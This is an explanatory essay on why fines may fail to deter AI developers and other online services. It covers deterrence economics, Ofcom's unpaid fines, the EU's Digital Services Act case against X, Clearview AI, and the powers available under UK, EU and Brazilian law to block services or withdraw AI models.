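# How to enforce rules on AI developers that fines do not deter

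## What makes a fine fail

Governments enforce most of their rules on companies with fines, which a regulator sets and imposes when it finds a breach. The main laws on artificial intelligence (AI) and online services work this way, including the European Union's AI Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, as do several bills before the US Congress.

Fines cost little to administer and leave the company in business, and a court can refund one imposed by mistake. But a fine deters a company only if the company expects to lose more than it gains by breaking the rule. Economists and lawyers identified the main reasons fines fail decades before anyone regulated AI: the regulator may be unable to collect the money, the company may gain more from the breach than any fine can take away, or whoever controls the company may want something other than money. Governments have other measures for such cases,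 from blocking a service to imprisoning a director, but both governments and researchers disagree among themselves about which to use on AI developers.

### The expected penalty

The usual starting point is the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which analysed lawbreaking as an ordinary choice. In Becker's model, a person commits an offence if he expects more utility from it than from using his time and resources in some other way. Becker meant the model to cover tax evasion, white-collar crime and traffic violations as well as robbery, so it extends easily to a company that ignores a regulator.

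The deterrent is the expected penalty: the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. A company with a 25% chance of paying a $4 million fine faces an expected penalty of $1 million, and a breach that earns more than that is worth the risk. Becker's own formula is a little richer:

EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

Here EU is the expected utility of the offence, p the chance of conviction, f the punishment in money terms, Y the income from the offence, and U the function that turns income into utility. The offender keeps Y − f if convicted and all of Y if not. If he values every dollar equally, the formula reduces to Y − p·f, and an offender with no profitable alternative gains from the offence whenever Y exceeds the expected penalty, p·f.

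Raising either the probability of conviction (p) or the punishment (f) makes an offence less attractive. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts commonly held that p matters more, though he knew of no prominent theory that explained why. He defined the income from an offence (Y) as "monetary plus psychic", so it includes satisfactions that have no price.

### Where the calculation breaks down

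Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when nobody can collect a penalty from it because it has too few assets or none within reach. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens the incentive to take care. Someone with $30,000 of assets treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because he loses $30,000 either way. Suppose an accident would do harm L, and spending x on precautions lowers its probability, p(x). Society does best when x + p(x)·L is as small as possible. A risk-neutral injurer whose assets y are below L minimises x + p(x)·y instead, so he takes too little care, or none if y is low enough. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant able to cause billions in losses.

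Insurance only partly solves this. If the person with $30,000 buys coverage for the full $100,000, 70% of his premium pays for losses he would never have borne himself, so he may reasonably buy no coverage.

Shavell wrote about compensation for accidents, but the same limit applies to fines. A fine larger than the assets a regulator can reach deters no more than one equal to them. A modest shortfall in assets need not ruin a fine, though. In Shavell's model, people under a negligence rule start to take proper care even when their assets are somewhat less than the harm they could cause, because care removes their whole liability rather than just making it less likely. A fine for breaking a rule works in much the same way, since a company that complies pays nothing. But a fine does not deter a company with no assets within reach, such as a start-up with no money or a foreign website with no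 assets in the country. Some such websites have left fines from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, unpaid.

A low chance of detection can make fines fail even against companies that have money. Coffee (1981), in *No Soul to Damn*, used the term "deterrence trap" for cases where the fine needed to deter a company is more than it could pay. He imagined a firm worth $10 million that could gain $1 million illegally. If the risk of getting caught is 8%, the fine must reach $12.5 million to cancel the gain, which is more than the firm is worth. Coffee thought such low risks were realistic because the victims of many corporate offences never learn that anyone harmed them. Letting the company pay in instalments helps little, because delay reduces the real value of the fine unless the court charges high interest.

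Coffee treats the company's wealth as the upper limit on a fine. For a very rich developer, the statutory maximum is usually lower, but the same calculation applies. If the gain from breaking a rule, divided by the chance of being fined, exceeds that maximum, the company can pay the fine in full and still profit on average.

Coffee also doubted that a company weighs risks as a single person would. A middle manager who faces a 50% chance of dismissal for missing a profit target may break a rule to meet it, even if this creates a 40% chance that the company will be convicted, because he would not bear the conviction himself. Raising the fine is an imperfect solution, since heavy fines also hurt shareholders and others who did nothing wrong, and judges hesitate to impose them.

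A fine can also fail because the owner cares little about losing money. In Becker's formula, adding a dollar to the fine lowers the offender's expected utility by p, the probability of conviction, times the value he puts on one more dollar. That value can be close to zero for a billionaire, or for someone who breaks the rule to win a technological race or make a political point. In many large companies other shareholders would object to the losses, but a controlling owner, meaning a person or group with enough votes to decide what the company does, can overrule them. Elon Musk, for instance, paid $20 million to settle a US securities case in 2018 and stayed on as Tesla's chief executive.

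### How large the fines can be

Most maximum fines in this field depend on turnover, a company's total yearly revenue. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Act's highest fines, 7% or €35 million, are for practices it bans outright. Since 2 December these have included AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

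The maximum fine for breaking the ban is the higher of the two figures for a large company, but Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that it is the lower for small and medium-sized companies. A start-up with €2 million of turnover therefore risks at most €140,000, even if investors value it at €1 billion.

The UK's Online Safety Act allows higher fines, of up to 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In the United States, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the bill's maximum penalty as $250,000 per violation per day. This is a periodic penalty, which grows for as long as the breach continues. A separate, bipartisan bill would impose a fine of $1 million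 per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

| Law or bill | Ceiling | For a developer with $50 billion of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% or €15 million | $1.5 billion |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% or €35 million | $3.5 billion |
| UK Online Safety Act | 10% or £18 million | $5 billion, if all its revenue qualifies |
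| Schatz–Warner bill | $250,000 per violation per day | about $91 million for one violation that lasts a year |

### A worked example

The $50 billion in the table is roughly OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of November 2026, a figure that Fortune reported in December. Suppose a developer of that size could gain $10 billion by breaking a rule on general-purpose models. The $10 billion is an assumption, chosen to make the sums easy. The developer breaks the rule if

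V(1 − q) > w · p · F

V is the value to the decision-maker of the gain from the breach, and q is the share of that gain that a restriction removes. w is the weight the decision-maker puts on money, p is the chance of a fine, and F is the size of the fine.

If the owner cares fully about money (w = 1), a fine is certain (p = 1) and there is no restriction (q = 0), the left side is $10 billion and the right side is $1.5 billion. The developer therefore breaks the rule, pays the maximum fine and keeps $8.5 billion. With a 50% chance of a fine, the right side falls to $750 million, and the fine would have to reach $20 billion to deter this developer. That is 40% of its yearly revenue, four times the percentage in the UK law and more than thirteen times the percentage in the EU law. The daily penalty in the Schatz–Warner bill would take about 110 years to reach $10 billion for a single violation,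 though it would take much less time if a regulator counted thousands of violations.

Suppose a restriction also takes away part of the gain. If a fine of $1.5 billion is certain, the restriction has to remove 85% of V before obeying the rule becomes the better choice. If a fine of $5 billion is certain, it has to remove only 50%. Fines and restrictions can therefore substitute for each other, as long as the owner minds paying.

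If w is 0.01, they no longer can. The certain fine of $1.5 billion then counts for only $15 million in the decision, so the restriction must remove 99.85% of the gain. Even if the fine were ten times larger, the restriction would have to remove 98.5%. As w approaches zero, so does the right side, and the outcome depends only on q.

The formula is only an illustration, because nobody can measure w and the inequality leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and staff who resign. The EU's percentage also applies to revenue from the previous financial year, so for a fast-growing company the maximum fine is a smaller share of current revenue. If the gain were only money, an owner who cared little about money would care little about the gain too, and w would cancel from both sides. A w near zero therefore describes an owner whose gain is mostly "psychic" in Becker's sense, not every rich owner.

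### When people read a fine as a price

All of this assumes that a fine adds a cost and changes nothing else. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested that assumption in Israeli day-care centres, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *A Fine Is A Price*, the study covered ten private centres in Haifa, of which six introduced a fine and four served as controls. For the first four weeks, Gneezy and Rustichini only counted the late parents. For the next twelve weeks, the six centres charged parents who were more than ten minutes late ten shekels per child, and then they dropped the charge.

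Parents were late more often after the fine was introduced, and lateness did not fall back after it was removed. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues) calls one explanation intuitively powerful, which is that the fine turned extra care into something parents could buy. In Becker's terms, being late had carried a psychic cost, perhaps guilt towards the teacher, and the small fine reduced that cost by more than it added in money.

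It is uncertain how far this result applies to companies, because the fine was small and the parents knew the teachers personally. A French city later fined late parents too, and after a year lateness had fallen. The city had explained that lateness caused trouble for staff, it charged more for longer delays and to richer parents, and it could exclude the child as a last resort. For AI rules, the Haifa result is a reason to worry particularly about small, predictable fines, which a company can budget for as the price of permission. It gives less reason to worry about penalties that can end in exclusion.

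### Incapacitation and the enforcement pyramid

Incapacitation, of which prison is the familiar example, stops a breach by removing the ability to commit it, whatever the offender wants. Lawyers have often held that the idea cannot apply to a company because it has no body to jail, and Coffee's deterrence trap starts from the same fact. W. Robert Thomas argues that lawyers have dismissed the idea too quickly, and *Corporate Incapacitation* (2019) supports his argument. A government can revoke a company's licence, block its service, order a product off the market or cut off its supplies. Each of these measures raises q in the inequality above, and none depends on w.

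These measures harm users and employees as well as the offender, so Coffee's objection to heavy fines applies to them even more strongly. They are also harder to undo, because a court can return a fine with interest but cannot make up for a year out of the market in the same way. Both are reasons to keep such measures in reserve. The best-known scheme for doing so is the enforcement pyramid, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

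The regulator starts with persuasion, at the base of the pyramid, and handles most cases there. Above that are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of a licence and finally revocation. The regulator moves up when a company resists and back down when it cooperates. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that the severe measures at the top make the mild ones at the bottom work, because a company that can see where resistance leads has a reason to settle early. They also warned that a regulator with only one drastic sanction is weak, because everyone knows it will rarely dare to use it. A law that offers only modest fines and a total ban has this weakness.

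### The competing views

Current proposals for AI differ mainly in which part of the inequality they would change. Supporters of better fines focus on p and F. EU lawmakers tied penalties to turnover, and Schatz and Warner would add a daily charge. Their bill would also make developers share new models with the government before release. Grube (2026) reported in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* that they and Senator Andy Kim had tried to force a vote on it.

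Others would act on q. The European Commission can already restrict a model's access to the EU market, and US Senate negotiators want a comparable power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*). Semafor reported that Representative Ro Khanna has called for certification of new models, which is closer to a licence, and for criminal penalties for companies.

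Personal liability penalizes a named director, manager or owner. It may deter a rich owner who is indifferent to fines, because few people are as indifferent to prison. Coffee urged prosecutors to pursue individuals and the firm together, partly because each defendant then has a reason to give evidence against the others.

Two further approaches target the businesses a developer depends on. The first, supplier leverage, enforces rules through app stores, payment firms, hosts and networks, and some of its supporters would extend it to a developer's customers. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed a national register of advanced models, enforced primarily by requiring third parties to use only registered models and secondarily by fining developers. The second approach works further up the supply chain, by controlling compute, the chips and data centres that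 train and run AI models. The US government is the main user of this approach and has required export licences for advanced AI chips bound for China since 2022.

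## The case for better fines

Supporters of better fines argue that regulators have rarely tried a fine that was large, quick and collectable all at once. If they are right, governments can fix weak fines by making them stronger, and will seldom need measures such as blocking, which also hurt users. The UK's record so far looks like evidence against this argument.

### Ofcom's unpaid fines

Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth over £7 million in all, according to *Online Safety Act*, a letter dated 6 October to a House of Lords committee from Oliver Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work. Only two providers had paid, and their fines came to £135,000. That is less than 2% of the total, so a provider that expected to pay at the average rate would treat a £1 million fine like one of less than £20,000. The total may have risen since. *Age Verification Laws* (2026),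 which the face-recognition company CaraComp published on 2 December, says that Ofcom has fined four providers £875,000.

How hard a fine is to collect depends mainly on where the company keeps its assets. If a company with UK assets does not pay, Ofcom usually asks a UK court for a judgment, which turns the fine into a debt that the court will enforce. Bailiffs can then seize assets to cover it. Griffiths called this process relatively straightforward.

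If the company has no UK assets, Ofcom has to find out who is behind it, and some providers make this difficult by incorporating in places where companies can register with little information. Ofcom needs someone to serve with court papers. It must also find assets abroad, often with help from foreign law enforcement agencies and private specialists. Even then, it may get the money only if a court in the country where the assets are held recognises the UK judgment. For a small fine, the search could easily cost more than it recovers.

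Griffiths expects large firms to pay more often because they typically have UK assets that Ofcom could pursue. Ofcom's early cases are a poor guide to such firms, since it concentrated on smaller services that posed particular risks to UK users, and the vast majority of those operate from overseas. This is a reasonable reply, but it is still only a prediction, and it does not apply to every AI developer. A company that runs an image generator from abroad, with a few staff and no UK office, is in much the same position as the websites that have not paid.

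### Companies that complied without paying

Several of the providers that Ofcom fined changed their conduct. On 4 September Ofcom (2026) fined a porn provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer a request for information. According to MLex's *Porn site operator fined £730,000 by UK regulator over age checks* (2026), the site was Xgroovy.com, which lacked adequate checks between July and November 2025. It later introduced them and blocked UK visitors.

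Other cases followed a similar course. Youngtek Solutions, which Ofcom fined £600,000 in May 2026, has added age checks to all four of its adult sites. The provider of fapello.com, which Ofcom fined £630,000 in July, blocked access from the UK instead. Ofcom fined 8579 LLC a total of £1.4 million in February. GMX (2026) reported that by then Ofcom's order to add checks covered only one remaining site.

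These four fines add up to £3.36 million, nearly half of Ofcom's total. Each is far larger than the £135,000 Ofcom had collected by October, so none of the four providers can have been among the two that had paid. Yet at least three of them stopped breaking the rule, by either checking ages or leaving the UK.

The timing suggests that the fines themselves did not cause the change. Youngtek's breach ended in September 2025, eight months before Ofcom fined it. The investigation, the prospect of a fine or the more serious threat of a court order may have prompted it to comply. Ofcom can ask a court to make other firms block a site or withdraw services from it while a breach continues, but not merely because the site has not paid a fine. A provider that complies but refuses to pay therefore avoids such an order. Griffiths suggested that Parliament consider making non-payment alone a ground for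 one.

Until then, the arrangement gives overseas sites a reason to comply once Ofcom investigates them, but little reason to comply earlier.

### The EU's fine on X

The European Commission's case against X, Elon Musk's social network, is a better test of what a fine does to a large company, because X has a subsidiary in the EU and can afford to pay. The Commission opened proceedings in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first fine under that law.

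The Commission's fine against X included €45 million for the blue checkmark (Euronews, 2025). When X was called Twitter, it gave the checkmark to accounts whose identity it had confirmed. X later sold it to subscribers, which the Commission found misled users. In *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, Fabbri (2026) notes that X's reviewers spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds on each account.

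Another €40 million was for obstructing researchers, who have a right under the DSA to study public data on large platforms. X approved no applications before 26 January 2024, and by May of that year it had rejected 95.8% of those it had received. The remaining €35 million was for X's public register of advertisements. Users could not search the register by what an advertisement said or who had paid for it, and they had to wait 3 minutes and 20 seconds for each report, even an empty one.

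X had 60 working days to explain how it would stop the deceptive use of the checkmark and 90 to submit an action plan on the other breaches, according to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. If the breaches continued, the Commission could add periodic penalties. The DSA caps these at 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or 5% of yearly turnover over a full year.

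X responded within months. In March 2026 it proposed changes to the checkmark, as Bloomberg's *Musk's X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026) reported. By July it was calling the accounts "premium" instead of "verified", according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

That month the Commission also approved X's plan for the other breaches (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised to make its advertising register faster and improve its search, screen researchers more quickly, and give eligible ones free data. It also promised to stop forbidding those researchers from automatically collecting public posts.

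The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had called the plan insufficient in June, mainly because of weaknesses in how X proposed to audit the changes. The Commission clarified several points and accepted the plan anyway. X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to carry it out and must then submit an independent audit. Nobody outside X can yet be sure how well the changes work.

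It is also unclear whether X has paid. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the payment, but added that X could either pay or provide a financial guarantee while it appealed. Eleven days later, Alaphilippe wrote in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (2026) that the Commission had declined to tell him which X had done. He argued that this silence wastes the fine, because other platforms learn little from a penalty the regulator will not discuss.

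X, its parent companies and Musk filed three cases against the decision at the EU's General Court on 16 February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. They argue that the Commission misread the law, violated their rights of defence and showed prosecutorial bias, according to GB News' *Elon Musk's X takes EU to court over £105m censorship fine*. The appeal does not suspend the action plan.

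This case is encouraging for supporters of fines. Musk is rich enough to ignore €120 million, yet his company changed a product and agreed to open its data while disputing the fine in court. The threat of a fine may also have worked on TikTok, which changed its practices and avoided one, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Fines Musk's X €120M, Firing Shot in Transatlantic Tech Showdown*.

But obeying probably cost X little. Renaming a checkmark and answering researchers' applications costs far less than withholding a profitable AI model, so the case does not show that a fine would outweigh a gain of billions. The Commission also took 31 months to get from opening proceedings to an accepted plan, long enough for a developer to release and retire several models.

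### Making fines larger and faster

Periodic penalties are the most direct remedy for delay. A company gains nothing by dragging out a case if each day's penalty exceeds what it earns that day from the breach. Ofcom set the penalty for Xgroovy's missing information at £200 a day until 3 November at the latest, or about £12,000 at most. Even at the DSA's maximum rate, a developer with $50 billion of annual turnover would owe $2.5 billion a year. If it earned $10 billion from the breach over two years, it would still be $5 billion ahead after paying the daily penalties.

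Another remedy is to base the fine on the offender's gain. US federal law already lets a criminal court fine an offender up to twice what the offence earned. For a company that cares only about money, a fine of twice the gain deters if the chance of paying it is above 50%. At the 8% risk in Coffee's example, that fine would be far too small to deter.

Unlike a capped fine, a fine based on the gain rises with the profits from a breach, however large they are. But the gain is hard to prove. A developer that skips a safety test to release its model before a rival may gain customers, investment and staff over several years, and a court would have to estimate how much of this came from skipping the test.

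The cost of training a developer's largest model is easier to estimate, and a law could use it as the maximum fine. This would be a suitable maximum for start-ups that spend heavily before they earn anything. The start-up that risks at most €140,000 under the AI Act would risk up to €50 million if it had spent €50 million on training. If the law also counted unreleased models, a developer couldn't lower its maximum fine by keeping its most expensive model private.

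Regulators would need reliable figures for the computing power each developer used. Training cost is also a poor measure of danger, since a specialised biological model can be cheap to train and still do serious harm. Basing fines on training cost could even lower the maximum fine for the largest developers. A company with $50 billion of turnover whose most expensive model cost $1 billion would face a lower ceiling than the AI Act's $1.5 billion.

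### Whose revenue counts

A fine linked to turnover also depends on which turnover the regulator includes. In the X case, the *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) treats X's EU subsidiary, two parent companies and Musk as one provider. Fabbri traces this approach to EU competition law, which presumes that a company that fully owns another has decisive influence over it. Because the fine falls on the whole group, X cannot avoid it by moving money from the subsidiary to a parent.

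The Commission could have counted the revenue of Musk's other businesses, such as SpaceX. Invezz's *EU hits Elon Musk's X with 140m fine* (2025) mentions earlier suggestions that it might. The Commission did not, and Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) described the fine as lower than expected. According to Eunews (2025), the Commission based the amount on the nature of the breaches, including their seriousness and duration, and not on total turnover.

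Counting the revenue of all an owner's companies could make the maximum fine much larger. Suppose an owner's social network earns €3 billion a year and his other companies earn €30 billion. The DSA's 6% cap on fines would be €180 million based on the network's revenue alone and almost €2 billion based on the whole group's. But a court would have to accept that companies in unrelated industries form a single unit, and their other shareholders would object to paying for a breach they had no part in.

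Even the revenue of a single company is open to dispute. Meta has gone to court over the worldwide revenue that Ofcom uses to calculate its maximum fines. It told the court that Ofcom had wrongly given itself the power to impose penalties of an "unprecedented level of magnitude", according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. If Meta wins and less revenue counts, the maximum fine falls in proportion.

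### Fines paid in shares

Coffee proposed a different answer to the deterrence trap in *No Soul to Damn*. In his "equity fine", a convicted company issues new shares and gives them to a public fund for victims of crime. A company with 95 million shares that issued 5 million more would give the fund 5% of its value. No cash leaves the business, so the fine is less likely to cause layoffs or higher prices. Existing shareholders bear the loss, because each now owns a smaller part of the company.

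A fine paid in shares can be much larger than a cash fine when a company is worth far more than the cash it holds, as many AI start-ups are. For a start-up that investors value at €1 billion, 5% of the shares is worth €50 million. Coffee also expected the fine to influence managers personally, since it would reduce the value of their stock options and create a large block of shares that a hostile bidder could buy. However, the fine cannot exceed the value of the whole company, so it still fails when deterrence requires a larger one. The fund that receives the shares would also profit if the offender prospered, at least until it sold them.

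Clearview AI shows what payment in shares can do and where it stops working. The US company built a face-recognition database from billions of photographs copied from the internet without asking the people in them. Between 2022 and 2024 the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it about €90 million in total. Clearview had no office in the EU and denied that EU law applied to it, and by late 2025 none of the four authorities had announced collecting the money. The French authority added €5.2 million to the unpaid debt in 2023 because Clearview had ignored its order. A privacy group has since filed a criminal complaint against the company's managers.

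In the United States, people whose faces were in the database sued Clearview, which did not have enough cash for a large settlement. In 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a deal that instead gave them a stake in the company, which they can cash in if Clearview goes public or is sold. The deal works much like Coffee's proposal, although it was a private settlement rather than a fine. A group of state attorneys general objected, partly because it did not require Clearview to change its practices.

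Payment in shares solved the problem of Clearview's lack of cash, but only because a US court could enforce orders against the company. A European regulator that cannot collect a fine from Clearview could not make it issue shares either.

### Which failures the repairs address

| Repair | When the regulator cannot collect | When the gain exceeds the fine | When the owner is indifferent to money |
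|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic penalty | No help | Works if the daily rate exceeds the daily gain | No help |
| Fine based on gain | No help | Works if a fine is likely enough and the company can pay | No help |
| Fine based on training cost | No help | Helps mainly with start-ups that have little revenue | No help |
| Counting the owner's other companies | Helps if they are liable and have assets within reach | Helps by raising the maximum | No help |
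| Fine paid in shares | Helps if the company lacks cash but a court can reach it | Helps up to the value of the company | No help through money alone |

The last column follows from the inequality used earlier. If the owner of the developer in that example gives money a hundredth of the normal weight, even a fine that is certain to be imposed would have to exceed $1 trillion, twenty times the developer's yearly revenue, to deter the developer.

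An equity fine might still deter such an owner if the new shares carried votes, because the owner could lose control of the company, whatever the shares were worth. Someone with 52% of the votes would be left with 49.4% if the new shares made up 5% of all votes after the issue. But many founders hold special shares with extra votes, which would protect them unless the court also removed the extra votes.

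## Blocking a service or taking it off the market

To block a service, a regulator only needs authority over the firms through which local users reach it, usually internet providers. A provider with offices and cables in a country cannot easily ignore a court there the way Clearview could ignore four European authorities. The regulator also does not have to find the assets of the company behind the service, work out what that company gained or guess what its owner cares about.

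A block can also cost a company more than the breach was worth, because it cuts off lawful business too. The developer in the earlier example has $50 billion of turnover and would gain $10 billion by breaking a rule. If a quarter of each came from the EU, a year-long block there would take away $2.5 billion of the gain and $12.5 billion of existing revenue. That total of $15 billion is $5 billion more than the whole gain, so the developer would do better to obey unless leaving the EU saved it at least $5 billion in costs.

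A block stops the breach only in the country that imposes it, so an owner who did not care about the money would still keep three quarters of the gain. A block may be enough when the harm falls on local users, as when an app sells fake nude images of schoolchildren, but not when a model could help someone in any country build a weapon.

### The UK's court orders

To block a service, Ofcom has to ask a court for business disruption measures, the Online Safety Act's term for orders that bind other firms.

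The milder kind is a service restriction order, which applies to firms that support or promote a site. Section 144 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* gives payment services, search engines, social networks and advertising technology as examples. Ofcom must show that the site's provider has broken an enforceable requirement and is still breaking it.

Ofcom must also show a reason for going to court, which would usually be that the provider has ignored an instruction in Ofcom's final decision. It can instead argue that the provider would probably ignore such an instruction, or that the risk to people in the UK is too serious to wait for one. An unpaid fine counts as a reason only if the decision contained no instructions, and only while the breach continues.

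The court then decides whether the order is appropriate for preventing harm to people in the UK and proportionate to the risk. It must consider the rights of the provider, the firms that would have to act, and UK users. An order can force a firm to end a contract, but the order must have an end date and, as far as possible, affect only how the service operates in the UK.

An access restriction order requires internet providers or app stores to impede access to a service. Under Section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom must also show that a service restriction order, which cuts off payments and advertising, has failed to prevent "significant harm" or probably would fail. Ofcom can therefore ask for a block straight away if the service restriction order would achieve little, as with a free forum that carries no advertisements.

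Both kinds of order have an interim version for cases too urgent to wait for a full investigation. Section 147 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* allows an interim block only if a breach is likely, the risk is too serious to wait for Ofcom to establish the breach, and there are prima facie grounds for expecting a full order to succeed. The interim order ends when it expires or when the court decides on the full order, whichever comes first.

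The Act rules out criminal proceedings once Ofcom has imposed a fine or a court has granted any of these business disruption orders, according to SCL's *Ofcom provisionally finds suicide forum in breach of Online Safety Act*.

Ofcom appears never to have obtained one of these orders, though it has threatened several services with them. Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026) mentions an earlier threat against the message board 4chan. When Ofcom began investigating X in January over images made with the chatbot Grok, it described a block as "a significant regulatory intervention" because of its effect on what people in the UK can see and use (Ofcom, 2026). Later that month its officials said a block would first have to clear a high bar, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'*.

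### The forum that blocked itself

Ofcom came closest to seeking a block in the case of a suicide forum that the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity, has linked to more than 130 deaths in the UK. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the forum's provider £950,000 and warned that it was preparing to go to court. The forum had already tried to shut out UK users, but Ofcom had found its measures ineffective and inconsistent. After the warning, the forum closed the main gap in those measures.

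On 20 July Ofcom (2026) announced that it had no legal options left. The vast majority of people in the UK could no longer reach the forum, and closing the remaining gaps would have affected users worldwide, whom the Act does not cover. Without a continuing breach, Ofcom had no grounds for an order. It had considered asking for a conditional order, which would take effect automatically if the forum reopened to the UK, but the Act does not allow one.

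The threat of a block achieved most of what a block would have done, without a hearing, so the power can be useful even without court orders. But the US-based provider, which had not paid its fine, can still readmit UK users at any time, and Ofcom would then have to show a new breach.

### What Ofcom wants changed

In his October letter to the House of Lords committee, Griffiths suggested changes to most stages of this process.

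| The law now | Ofcom's suggestion |
|---|---|
| The breach must be continuing | Pre-emptive orders against services that have stopped but could easily start again |
| An unpaid fine is not enough by itself | Orders for non-payment alone |
| An interim order requires a likely breach | Grounds to suspect a breach, if the case is urgent and the public interest is at risk of serious harm |
| The Act does not expressly provide for mirror sites, which are copies of a blocked site at new addresses | "Dynamic" orders that extend to copies without a return to court |
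| Only a court can order urgent measures | A power for Ofcom itself to make a provider act in an urgent case |

Lowering the threshold for interim orders would probably save the most time. Griffiths explained that an interim order is currently hardly quicker than a full one, because proving a likely breach takes nearly as much evidence. Dynamic orders would be the least novel change, since English courts have for years let copyright owners add new addresses to blocks on piracy sites.

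Orders for not paying a fine would be a bigger change. The courts now ask whether an order would prevent harm, and a porn site that has introduced proper age checks but ignores its fine may no longer be causing any. Parliament would have to let courts block a lawful service to collect a debt. Griffiths argues that if a site could lose its UK income for refusing to pay, more sites would pay, and more might obey the rules in the first place.

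Ministers seem open to giving Ofcom more power. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, acknowledged "a problem" with Ofcom's ability to enforce the rules (Koopman, 2026, *Lisa Nandy admits 'problem' with Ofcom enforcement of online safety rules*). Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that Ofcom may ask for more power when it reaches the limits of the Act (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, 2026, *Oral evidence*).

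In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026), the lawyer Graham Smith argues that companies must be able to predict what the law requires of them, and that politicians tend to picture only large social networks when they design it. The government estimated that the Act would cover 100,000 providers worldwide. Of the 25,000 in the UK, it expected 80% to have fewer than ten employees. A lower threshold for interim orders would apply to all these providers, and a volunteer who runs a forum is much less able than X to contest an urgent application.

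### Restricting access under the Digital Services Act

A block is harder to obtain under the DSA than under the UK law. A national regulator must first require the company's managers to examine the problem, adopt a plan to end the breach and report on their progress. If that fails, the regulator can ask a court to restrict access temporarily, but only if the breach is causing serious harm and involves a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. These conditions appear in Prighter's *Chapter 4*, a copy of the DSA's enforcement rules.

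Before going to court, the regulator must normally give interested parties at least two weeks to comment, according to the text in Prighter's *Article 51*. A restriction lasts four weeks, but the court can allow extensions. For the largest platforms, once the European Commission has exhausted its own powers, it can ask the national regulator to start this process.

The request would often go to Ireland, where X and several other American platforms have their EU headquarters. Ireland's *Digital Services Act 2024* (Law Reform Commission edition) lets the media regulator seek a block only if it has exhausted its other powers and they could not have prevented the serious harm.

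No regulator is known to have obtained a restriction this way. The misleading checkmark and slow advertising register for which the Commission fined X could not have justified one, because they did not threaten anyone's life. The route might work against a chatbot that encouraged suicide or an app that produced images of child abuse, if the DSA covered the service.

### Withdrawing a model under the AI Act

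Article 93 of the AI Act, which became enforceable on 2 August 2026, lets the Commission act against general-purpose models themselves. As Stan reported, the powers apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are.

The Commission would normally start by demanding documents, and it can fine a company for refusing them. It can then evaluate the model, with access to it if needed. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk (one large enough to affect the EU as a whole), the Commission can request measures to reduce that risk. It can also request that the company restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies already with customers. Before making any of these requests, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and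 can make binding any promises the company offers about systemic risk.

Article 93 still relies on fines. The Commission requests the measure from the provider, and a provider that refuses faces a fine with the same maximum as for the original breach. The article does not let the Commission order internet service providers to block the model. The developer that would pay $1.5 billion to keep $10 billion could therefore refuse to withdraw its model for the same reason.

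If a developer refused to withdraw a model when the Commission told it to, many European businesses would still hesitate to use it. The Commission also has stronger powers when the same company makes both a model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Amendments adopted in July put such products under the Commission's direct supervision and allow daily penalties, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The Commission is not known to have used Article 93.

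### Brazil's block of X

Brazil has gone further than the UK or the EU. In 2024 its Supreme Court blocked X nationwide in a dispute that also involved unpaid fines, X's lack of a legal representative there and another of its owner's companies.

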